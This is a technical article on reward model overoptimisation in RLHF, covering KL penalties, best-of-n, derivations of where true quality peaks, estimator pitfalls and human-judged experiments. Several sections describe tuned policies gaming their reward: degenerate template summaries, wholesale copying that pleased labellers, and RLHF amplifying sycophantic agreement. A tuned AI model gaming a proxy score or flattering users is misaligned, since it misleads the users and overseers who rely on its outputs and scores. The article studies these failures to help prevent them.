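# Reward model overoptimisation under KL penalties, and how strong the penalty should be

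## Reward models, the KL penalty and the peak in quality

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model toward answers that people like, for tasks where nobody can write down a rule for what makes an answer good. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a numerical score, and the language model then trains to raise that score. The score is an estimate, and it is most reliable on text similar to what people compared, so developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the tuned model moves away from its starting point. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most popular restraint on the tuning, present in most implementations as of 2026. A strong penalty leaves the model almost unchanged. If the penalty is weak, the score rises a lot, but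 the answers often start to get worse while it is still rising.

### One summary through the pipeline

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tuned OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man is nervous about his first ever date, which is the next day. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival, and he wants to know what to bring. A summary has to convey this in fewer than 48 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one.

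The team first fine-tuned pretrained models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate the summaries Reddit users had written for their own posts. On the beach post, the larger of these supervised models mentioned the girl and the beach but left out that this was a first date. Each model is a policy, which means that, given a post x, it assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible summary y. The frozen supervised model also serves as the reference policy π_ref, from which the KL penalty later measures distance.

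Hired labellers then read a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The released dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons. Labellers agreed with one another on only 72% of the pairs in the training data.

The reward model starts as a copy of the supervised model, with an added output layer that produces a single number r(x,y). For a pair in which the labeller preferred summary y₁ to summary y₂, the training loss is

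loss = −log σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

averaged over all the comparisons. Lambert derives this from the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which every item has a hidden strength e^r and a judge picks the first of two items with probability e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)). Dividing through gives σ(r₁ − r₂), and minimising the loss is the same as making the observed choices as probable as possible. If two summaries of the beach post score 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a labeller picks the first is 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller does so and 1.31 if not. Only the difference between scores enters the formula, which leaves the zero point free; Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the Reddit users' own summaries averaged 0.

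In the last stage, the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, writes summaries, and receives the reward model's score for each complete summary. The usual training algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), raises the probability of sampled summaries that did better than a separate network predicted and lowers the probability of those that did worse. PPO also limits how far one update can move the policy from its recent version. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that this differs from limiting the policy's distance from the starting model.

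After this stage the 6.7-billion-parameter policy summarised the beach post with the first date, the cycling and the nerves all included.

### KL distance

The penalty needs a measure of how far the policy has moved, and the standard choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π} [ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The KL divergence measures how much likelier the tuned policy makes its own answers than the reference policy does. For each answer drawn from the tuned policy, we divide its probability under the tuned policy by its probability under the reference policy and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats if they are natural logarithms. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two policies are identical.

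Suppose only two answers exist, A and B, and the reference policy gives each of them half the time. A tuned policy that gives A 90% of the time has a KL distance of 0.9·log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. A policy that always gives A reaches log 2, about 0.69 nats, and no policy can get further from this reference. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes 0.37 to 0.51. Because of this asymmetry, "distance" is a loose term for KL, and Lambert calls it a colloquialism, though it is widely used.

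Because of the direction of the formula, the penalty most strongly discourages text that the reference policy would almost never write. In the example, dropping answer B altogether gives a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats. If the reference policy had given A only 1% of the time, moving A up to 90% would give 3.8 nats.

Distances are much larger for whole summaries, because the log-ratios of the individual tokens add up. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues was 18 nats from its reference policy. A log-ratio of 18 means that a summary is about 66 million times more likely under the trained policy than under the reference. Spread evenly over 40 tokens, that makes each token about 1.6 times more likely. Averaging over every possible summary is infeasible, so training code estimates the distance from summaries sampled from the policy. It adds up the log-probabilities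 of their tokens under each model, then subtracts the reference total from the policy total.

### The penalised reward

With the penalty in place, the training maximises

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

The first term is the reward model's score. The second deducts β points for every nat by which the policy has made the answer more likely than it was under the reference policy, and adds points at the same rate if the policy has made it less likely. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the deduction equals β times the KL distance, so β, the penalty strength, is measured in points of score per nat. For a given β, the best attainable policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^(r/β).

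Stiennon and colleagues set β to 0.05 in their main runs, which made the penalty substantial. At 18 nats it deducts 0.9 points on average, and by the pairwise formula a labeller should prefer a summary that scores 0.9 points higher 71% of the time. The KL distance also falls steeply as β rises. In three runs against an earlier reward model, the policy ended at 19.0 nats with a β of 0.05, 9.4 nats with 0.07 and 3.8 nats with 0.10.

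These values of β mean little apart from the reward models they were used with, because doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving β, and research groups scale their scores differently. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) rescaled its scores to a variance of 1, whereas the later summarisation project only shifted the average. A β of 0.05 in one paper may therefore constrain the policy more than a β of 0.1 in another.

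Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single mode, where it produces the same kind of answer repeatedly, and it keeps the outputs from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on. Splitting the logarithm shows where each effect comes from. The term −β log π(y|x) is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability widely, and the term +β log π_ref(y|x) rewards it for text to which the starting model assigns high probability.

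Some samples in the paper by Ziegler and colleagues separate the effect of variety from the effect of staying close to the reference policy. They tuned a small GPT-2 model to continue excerpts from novels, using as the reward a score from a classifier that recognises positive product reviews. Without a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, two separate continuations of one excerpt were identical, and both read "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" With only an entropy bonus, the continuations differed from each other but were still gibberish. The policy had to stay close to the reference policy to produce readable text.

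The second reason, which affects quality throughout tuning, is that reward models have errors a policy can exploit. The summarisation reward models favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model scored the improved version higher less than two thirds of the time, while human evaluators preferred it about 76% of the time. Training tends to move a policy toward whatever scores well, and the tuned policies did write longer summaries. Labellers also liked the extra coverage, so some of the added length was a real improvement, but the score alone cannot separate that improvement from the effect of the reward model's bias.

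The penalty predates this kind of language-model tuning. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained recurrent networks on melodies and on text codes for molecules, then tuned them with rewards such as rules of music theory. Earlier work had used the pretrained network only as a starting point and let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Jaques and colleagues thought this unwise when hand-written rewards "cannot be fully trusted", and borrowed from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent earns reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Their objective divides the reward by a constant c and subtracts the KL distance, which is equivalent to the penalised reward above with c in place of β. Ziegler and colleagues credited this work when they applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model and a reward learned from human choices. In their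 style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labellers judged only how positive or how vivid a continuation was.

### Best-of-n

There is a way to push up the score with no tuning of the policy at all. In best-of-n, one samples n answers from the reference policy and keeps the answer with the highest score. This selection amounts to a new policy, and its KL distance has a well-known formula:

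KL ≈ log n − (n−1)/n.

The formula comes from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of an answer drawn from the reference policy is uniformly distributed. The highest of n uniform draws has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning draws gives the distance from the reference policy. This distance is 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 5.2 for best-of-512. It grows so slowly that Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 samples per prompt to reach about 10 nats.

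In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the KL distance, though many papers state it as an equality. In their counterexample, the original model chooses between two answers with equal probability. Best-of-2 then gives the better answer three quarters of the time, so the true distance is 0.13 nats, while the formula gives 0.19. As n grows, the true distance never exceeds log 2, but the formula's value increases without limit.

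The formula overshoots because its derivation treats every sample as a new answer, and here most samples are copies. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With 64 samples and no answer likelier than one in a million, that is less than 0.01 nats, so the formula is usually accurate for summaries of ordinary length, though it can be badly off for one-word answers.

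Best-of-n is a useful comparison for PPO because its KL distance from the reference policy takes almost no work to calculate. However, Stiennon and colleagues found that when the two methods had the same average score, labellers judged them about equal in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the reference policy. A KL distance that is safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for PPO.

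### Proxy score, gold score and human judgement

Papers on this subject plot several different quantities as "reward". The proxy score is the number that tuning maximises. It takes very little computation, and a developer can track it at every training step. The proxy score stands in for true quality, which is how suitable human judges would rate the policy's own answers. Measuring true quality takes people, time and money.

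Because of that expense, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they call the gold model. They used it to label the preferred answer in 100,000 pairs, trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels, and tuned policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. This design makes it practical to measure quality at hundreds of points. It also makes the labels more consistent than human ones, since the gold model always marks its higher-scoring answer as preferred, whereas human labellers disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. The gold model is itself a learned approximation of people, so a fall in gold score shows that the proxy and the gold model have diverged, but not whether people would notice a decline at the same point.

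Human judgements also need to be interpreted with care. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred one tuned policy's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, even though the policy mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and conceded that what the labellers rewarded did not match the quality they had wanted. This is why the definition of true quality includes the word "suitable".

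Overoptimisation is the regime in which further gains in proxy score lower true quality. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy score even on new prompts, and the problem is what the score measures. The peak is the point just before the decline, where true quality is highest, and it can be expressed as a penalty strength, a KL distance or a training step. As Stiennon and colleagues lowered β, human labellers liked the summaries more at first, and then less.

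A developer about to tune a model therefore has to find the penalty strength, β, that leaves the policy near its peak quality. New human ratings of outputs from several policies, each tuned with a different β, would locate the peak, but they cost money. Whether a cheaper method can locate it is a harder question. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, and the comparisons used to train the reward model mostly cover answers from earlier policies, so neither can locate the peak by itself.

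## How penalty strength shapes the tuned model and places the peak

For any β, the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula. The formula lets us calculate, for a single prompt, how far the policy moves as the penalty weakens, how fast the proxy score rises and where true quality peaks.

### The best policy for a given β

Fix one prompt, and write r̂(y) for the proxy score of an answer y and r*(y) for its true quality. Averaged over the policy's answers, the penalised reward is

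J(π) = E_π[r̂] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

Now consider the policy

π_β(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) e^(r̂(y)/β).

The constant Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r̂(y) = β log(π_β(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r̂ in the objective makes the π_ref terms cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π_β).

The first term is the same for every policy, and a KL divergence is zero only when its two policies are identical, so π_β is the unique maximiser. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof and uses it to show that any other policy's objective value is below the optimum by β times KL(π‖π_β), measured in nats.

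Under this formula, if one answer scores a point more than another, tuning multiplies the odds in its favour by e^(1/β). That factor is about 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 0.5 and 485 million when β is 0.05. Adding a constant to every score for the prompt doesn't change the tuned model, because the constant cancels in Z.

### Reading the optimum as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The prior is the reference policy. If the scores are shifted so that the highest is 0, the likelihood is e^(r̂(y)/β), treated as the probability that answer y passes a test of being good. The posterior π_β is then the distribution of answers given that they pass. Maximising J is the same as minimising KL(π‖π_β), so the training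 is variational inference, which approximates a posterior with the closest available distribution.

On this view, the objective should include a KL penalty even when the reward model is perfect, because the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single answer.

The penalty strength β sets how much weight the reward score carries as evidence. Halving β squares the likelihood, which has the same effect as a second independent test with the same result. Tuning at β = 0.05 therefore gives one score the weight that twenty agreeing independent tests would have at β = 1. Because the score comes from a single reward model, that model's errors are also counted twenty times.

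Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given, and concede that their account offers little guidance on settings such as β. Adding uncertainty about the reward does not fix this by itself. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) averages the likelihood over the possible rewards of each answer, and finds that this is equivalent to giving each answer an effective score of β log E[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. If an answer's reward is equally likely to be 0 or −4, its mean is −2, but its effective score is −0.68 when β is 1 and −0.35 when β is 0.5. Plain Bayesian averaging thus favours the answers whose reward is most uncertain, and does so more strongly as the penalty weakens.

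### The condition for the peak

It is easier to follow the policy as the penalty weakens by using λ = 1/β, which is 0 at the reference policy and grows from there. Differentiating the logarithm of the optimal policy gives

d log π_λ(y)/dλ = r̂(y) − E_λ[r̂],

so answers that score above the policy's current average become more likely and the rest become less likely. For any property f of an answer, it follows that

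dE_λ[f]/dλ = Cov_λ(f, r̂),

where the covariance is over answers from the current policy. Setting f to the proxy score and then to true quality gives the first and third lines below:

- proxy score: dE_λ[r̂]/dλ = Var_λ(r̂)
- KL distance: dKL/dλ = λ Var_λ(r̂)
- true quality: dE_λ[r*]/dλ = Cov_λ(r̂, r*)

The second line comes from writing the KL distance as λE_λ[r̂] − log Z and differentiating with respect to λ. The derivative of log Z is E_λ[r̂], which cancels the matching term in the derivative of λE_λ[r̂].

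A variance is never negative, so the proxy score and the KL distance cannot fall as the penalty weakens. True quality rises only while its covariance with the proxy score is positive, and it peaks where that covariance passes through zero. At that point, the tuned policy's higher-scoring answers no longer tend to be better. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) states the same condition for a proxy that keeps improving while true value stalls or falls.

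Dividing the first and third lines by the second shows that an extra nat of KL distance adds β points of proxy score and β·Cov/Var points of true quality. Cov/Var is the slope of the regression line of true quality on proxy score among the current answers.

The covariance is calculated across answers to the same prompt. A reward model that gives higher scores on easy prompts may correlate well with human ratings across a dataset, but this part of the correlation doesn't help improve the policy, because tuning changes only the answers. When the same β applies to many prompts, average quality peaks where the within-prompt covariances average zero, and by then some prompts are already past their own peaks.

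The condition also implies that true quality can decline only if the average quality of answers falls over some range of high proxy scores. Reweighting changes how often the policy gives answers with each proxy score, but does not change the average true quality of answers at that score. If that average keeps rising with the score, the covariance stays positive and quality never peaks. This happens when true quality and the reward model's errors are independent and normally distributed. Such errors slow the gain but never reverse it, though heavy-tailed errors have worse effects.

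### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. The dull answer has a reference probability of 0.899, a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 0. The good answer has a reference probability of 0.1, a proxy score of 2 and a true value of 1. The bad answer has a reference probability of 0.001 and a true value of −3, but the reward model gives it a proxy score of 4.

| β | Dull / good / bad | KL distance | Proxy score | True quality | Covariance |
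|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 89.9% / 10.0% / 0.1% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 76.3% / 23.1% / 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 53.1% / 43.7% / 3.2% | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.88 | 45.8% / 49.4% / 4.8% | 0.67 | 1.18 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 9.6% / 58.5% / 31.9% | 2.66 | 2.45 | −0.37 | −1.75 |

To see why the covariance changes sign, write it as a sum over pairs of answers. Each pair contributes the product of its two probabilities, its difference in proxy score and its difference in true value:

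Cov = 2·p_dull·p_good − 12·p_dull·p_bad − 8·p_good·p_bad.

At the start, the bad answer is so rare that the first term dominates. At the peak, the first term is 0.45, and the other two, −0.26 and −0.19, cancel it. Setting the sum to zero gives a quadratic equation in e^(2/β) whose positive root is 9.70, so the peak is at β = 0.88.

True quality falls much faster when β is too low than when it is too high. Doubling β from its best value lowers true quality by 0.12 points, while halving it lowers true quality by 1.25. Below a β of about 0.60, the tuned policy is worse than the reference policy. The KL and proxy columns do not depend on the true values, so different true values could move the peak without changing either column.

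The example is a case of a general result. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved that the total change in any behaviour between the reference policy and π_β equals the covariance, among reference answers, between that behaviour and e^(r̂/β)/Z. As β falls, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores, so a few rare answers with very high scores can reverse the direction of the change. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the same identity and use it to estimate the gain in score from samples of the untuned model, before any training. Estimating the gain in true quality this way would require human ratings of those samples. In the three-answer example, a developer who rated a few hundred samples would probably never see the bad answer.

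### Why early gains follow the square root of KL distance

Near the reference policy the variance of the proxy score has barely changed from its starting value σ². The KL distance is then about ½λ²σ², and the gain in proxy score is about λσ². Eliminating λ gives

gain in proxy score ≈ σ √(2·KL),
gain in true quality ≈ ρ σ* √(2·KL),

where σ* is the standard deviation of true quality among reference answers, and ρ is its correlation with the proxy score. The first steps are cheap because the KL distance grows with the square of λ, while the gain grows in proportion to λ.

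In the example, the second formula correctly predicts a gain in true quality of 0.11 at a β of 2. At a β of 0.5, it predicts a gain of 0.63, but quality actually falls by 0.47. The square-root rule describes only the start of the quality-distance curve and cannot predict the peak, although the fitted curves meant to predict it are based on this rule.

Korbak and colleagues cite an observation by Bai and colleagues that reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL distance throughout training, and say that the Bayesian account had yet to explain it. The expansion above explains the early part of this pattern. It would also explain the rest if the reference answers' scores were normally distributed, because exponential reweighting would then shift the mean without changing the variance. More generally, Mroueh (2024) proved in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large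 Language Models* that if the reward has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution or rarer, the gain cannot exceed a constant multiple of the square root of the KL distance.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues replace this limit with an exact expression. The gain in proxy score at the optimum equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β), with no condition on the tails. This shows that the square-root law cannot hold exactly for all reward models, which they present as disproving it. But when the tuned model is close to the reference model, the two divergences are nearly equal and the formula reduces to the square root.

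### Where the errors come from

With a perfect reward model, tuning would produce a policy proportional to π_ref·e^(r*/β). Tuning on the proxy multiplies each answer's weight by a further e^((r̂ − r*)/β), a factor that grows exponentially with the proxy's error. The bad answer in the example scores 7 points too high, so its weight relative to the dull answer is inflated 33 times at a β of 2, about 1,100 times at 1 and about 1.2 million times at 0.5.

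Errors this large are most likely for answers that labellers rarely compared. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, work through an example with three answers, a table of scores instead of a neural network, and labellers who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The first answer has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third once.

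The thousand comparisons give an accurate estimate of the gap between the first two answers. In the single comparison between the first and third answers, the first is better and wins with probability 0.73. If the third wins instead, which has probability 0.27, the training loss −log σ(r̂₃ − r̂₁) keeps falling as the third answer's score rises, so no finite score minimises it. A policy tuned on these scores will then settle on the third answer, whose true reward is 0.

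The problem gets worse with more answers. Among many answers that labellers compared only once, some will almost certainly have won by luck, and tuning pushes the model towards the answers with the highest scores. Zhu and colleagues note that in larger versions of their example, the chance of an arbitrarily large error approaches 1.

Real reward models do not reach infinite scores, partly because developers usually stop after one pass through the comparisons. Stopping early helps because it limits the influence of a lucky win. In the tabular case, after one gradient step from equal scores, an answer's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. An answer with one lucky win then has a margin of 1, while the first answer has a margin of about 460. Zhu and colleagues build on this by gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's own predictions, which keeps the scores of rarely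 compared answers near their starting values. In a test with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, policies tuned on ordinary reward models overoptimised within a few thousand steps, while the gold score kept rising under the new method.

They call sparse comparisons the root cause of overoptimisation, but allow in their conclusion that bias may also contribute. Collecting more comparisons does not reduce bias. If labellers systematically prefer answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief, the reward model learns that preference more precisely from a larger dataset. Shapira and colleagues show that, for small λ, agreement increases exactly when agreeing answers have a higher mean score than correcting ones. The size of the increase depends on p(1 − p), where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree, so there is little agreement to amplify if that model almost never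 agrees with false beliefs.

Both kinds of error can be hard to detect in the reference policy's answers. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes proxy and gold rewards that match well early in training but diverge once the policy gives answers that the comparisons do not cover. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the policy's average reward error by the root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution, multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the policy leaves that distribution. If the comparisons in the three-answer example come from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is 0.39, and the coefficient is 1.8 at a β of 1 and 10.3 at a β of 0.5. The actual average overestimate is 0.11 at the reference policy, 0.66 at a β of 1 and 2.82 at a β of 0.5.

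### Why a real β means less than the formula suggests

The effect of β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. Rescaling the scores to a standard variance only partly solves this, because their spread also differs between prompts. While the policy is close to its starting point, its KL distance from that point is about σ²/(2β²), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for answers to one prompt. If σ is twice as large for one prompt as for another, the same β allows four times the KL distance on that prompt. The scale can also change as the reward model trains, because further passes through the data tend to widen the score differences, as in the single-comparison example.

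Training may also never reach the policy that the formula describes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible score at each KL distance for a 1-billion-parameter summariser and for a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for safety. Best-of-n stayed close to this limit, but PPO and a related method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), fell well below it at every distance tested, even though the comparison used the best runs from an extensive search over settings. The limit was estimated by reweighting 10,000 samples, so the estimate cannot extend beyond a KL distance of log 10,000, or 9.2 nats.

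The shortfall may arise partly because a weak penalty leaves little to gain from training all the way to π_β. When β is 0.05, a policy 10 nats from π_β scores only half a point lower on the objective. Where a run stops then depends heavily on the number of steps and the learning rate, and the peak along its path may occur at a different distance than the peak along the optimal path.

The third difficulty is that training code estimates the KL term from sampled answers, and two programs with the same β can apply different penalties. Training requires the gradient of the KL distance, which shows how to change the policy to reduce that distance. Subtracting the sampled log-ratio from the reward, as in the penalised reward described earlier, gives the right gradient on average. Many programs instead put an estimate of the KL distance into the loss function and differentiate it automatically.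 *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this method ignores how changing the policy alters which answers it samples. For the plain log-ratio, the resulting gradient averages to zero whatever the value of β, so the KL term applies no penalty.

A popular alternative estimate adds π_ref/π − 1 to the log-ratio to reduce noise. Differentiating this version gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped, and the optimum becomes

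π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r̂(y)),

with c chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The swapped divergence charges very little for making a rare answer common. In the three-answer example at a β of 1, the policy would give the bad answer 73% of the time, compared with 3% under the intended penalty. That calculation treats each answer as a single unit. Real programs apply the estimate token by token, which Tang and Munos show does not match the swapped divergence for whole answers either.

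*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested these choices on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. A program checked the answers, so the results concern training behaviour, not errors in a learned reward. Training was stable with the plain log-ratio in the reward. Putting the same log-ratio in the loss made some runs unstable, and the stable ones performed much like runs with no penalty. Putting the alternative estimate in the reward caused full or partial collapse at every β tested. Putting it in the loss kept training stable but produced worse models than the plain log-ratio in the reward.

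How the penalty is calculated also matters. The AlpacaFarm training code counts a negative log-ratio as zero, which overstates the KL distance. For the earlier two-answer policy at 0.37 nats, it would give 0.53. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization of RLHF*, held β at 0.02 and varied only the form of the penalty. Win rates against a fixed OpenAI model, judged by language models, ranged from 46.7% with the plain log-ratio to 49.8% with a different divergence. With no penalty, the win rate was 48.2%. They trained only 0.2% of the model's parameters, which may by itself have limited how far the policy moved.

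Other programs cap the log-ratio at a threshold to keep rare samples from destabilising training. Tang and colleagues point out that this changes the objective, and that more samples cannot correct the change. Once an answer's log-ratio reaches the threshold, the penalty on that answer stops growing even if the answer becomes more likely. At a β of 0.5, the bad answer in the example has a log-ratio of 5.8, so a threshold of 3 would cut its penalty almost in half.

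## What human judges found in summarisation and instruction following

Two OpenAI projects, one on summarisation and one on instruction following, tuned models at a range of KL penalty strengths (β) and asked people to judge the results. In both, quality peaked at an intermediate β. An earlier OpenAI project used only one setting per task in its human evaluations, but it showed that labellers can prefer wrong answers, which limits what any such experiment can reveal about true quality.

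### The summarisation sweep

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against the same reward model, with a different β for each policy. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written for the same posts. Optimising against the reward model improved the summaries at first, but labellers then preferred them less often than the reward model predicted. With further optimisation, labellers judged the summaries to be worse while the reward model's score kept rising.

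The researchers describe the reward model at that stage as "anti-correlated with human preferences", meaning that past the peak, policies with higher average scores win fewer comparisons. The reward model may still rank ordinary summaries well, even though policies at this stage no longer write them.

According to *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's account of the project, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries. Few human-written summaries score higher, so the reward model had little human writing to learn from above that level.

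The reward model used in the sweep was also trained on few summaries from tuned policies. This early model had 1.3 billion parameters and learned from about 47,000 comparisons. Only 2,599 of them included a summary from a policy tuned with PPO, and that policy had a β of 0.35 and was 1.8 nats from its starting model. The most heavily selected summaries in the data came from best-of-63, at 3.2 nats, while the sweep went as far as 250 nats.

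At that distance, the policy used one template for nearly every summary. For a 28-year-old who wants to try gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" It then listed the harm to his fitness and ended with a profane plea for change. In other summaries, a landlord "stubbornly postponees" repairing a fridge and a roommate "stubbornly" pockets the rent. The same misspellings recur across summaries. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries are long and bad but still give the rough gist of each post.

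Many of the sampled summaries end by begging for help, and a test on the project's final reward models suggests that the reward favoured such endings. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. The 1.3-billion-parameter reward model still preferred the version with the question about two thirds of the time, while the 6.7-billion-parameter one preferred the original 75% of the time. The smaller model had probably learned to reward requests for advice everywhere because they are a sensible ending for many of the other posts.

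Labellers later judged summaries from policies tuned against the early reward model, at KL distances of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. About 12,000 of the comparisons used to train the final reward models include at least one such summary. These models therefore had much better data on tuned policies, so the peak in the published sweep may not apply to them.

How often the reward model agrees with human labellers hints at whether the final policies had passed the peak, where the covariance between score and quality is zero. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare pairs of summaries written by the same policy, and recorded how often the larger reward model preferred the same summary. It agreed with labellers on 70% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model and on 62% of pairs from the tuned policy of the same size, which was 14 nats from the supervised model. Labellers agreed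 with one another on only about 60% of the tuned policy's pairs, so the reward model did about as well as a person could. Agreement above 50% suggests that this policy had not passed its peak, but doesn't prove it, because agreement counts every pair equally and a few terrible summaries with very high scores could still make the covariance negative.

### ROUGE as the optimised score

Earlier researchers had often tuned summarisers to maximise ROUGE, a formula that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test ROUGE and three learned reward models as proxies. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, kept the one each proxy ranked highest, and had labellers judge the selected summaries.

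Human preference peaked sooner when answers were selected by ROUGE than by any of the reward models, and the peak was substantially lower. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the proxies' different scales cannot explain the gap. It also involves no reinforcement learning, so a peak can appear without any fault in PPO. By the usual formula, best-of-2,048 is 6.6 nats from the starting model, so selecting by ROUGE had started to reduce human preference at a fairly short distance.

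ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models and about 50% of pairs from the tuned model, the latter being no better than chance. People preferred the tuned policies' summaries, but these had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models' summaries, so a developer who used ROUGE to choose β would have rejected the better models.

The penalty rewards text to which the starting model assigns high probability, and the same data show whether labellers prefer such text. They preferred the summary that the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model rated more probable in 54% of pairs written by that model, but in only 47% of pairs written by the tuned policy. Length explains some of this, because labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, which have lower total probability. By this stage, the penalty was helping by keeping the policy where the reward model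 was still reliable, rather than by directly improving the summaries.

### When labellers reward the wrong thing

Ziegler and colleagues first studied the penalty with an automatic judge, a sentiment classifier. Without a penalty, their GPT-2 model wrote gibberish, but its average score corresponded to a 99.97% probability that the text was positive. With a penalty, allowing a larger KL distance raised the score but made the text less natural. After two million training episodes, PPO scored well below the best possible at each distance, though longer training largely closed the gap.

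For its tasks with human labellers, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL distance, which was 10 nats for positive continuations of novels and 6 nats for vivid ones. People preferred the tuned continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive task and 86% for the vivid one. Both distances clearly worked, but each task used only one, so the results don't show whether another would have been better.

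Their summarisation results are more troubling. The policy trained on 60,000 human labels copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its news summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, but they liked the even simpler method of copying the first three sentences better.

Copying did make summaries more accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model, 26 from the copying policy made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 from a supervised model that paraphrased. The researchers told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and the starting model was already accurate when it copied, so training reinforced copying.

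The labellers' standards also differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but agreed with the labellers less than half the time. If these labellers had judged a sweep of β, they would have favoured the setting whose copied summaries they found most convincing. More ratings from the same people would only have identified that setting more precisely.

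One accident in the project shows how little the KL penalty does to correct a bad reward. A coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed the policy toward the lowest-rated text while keeping it close to natural language. Labellers were instructed to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, and the model learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

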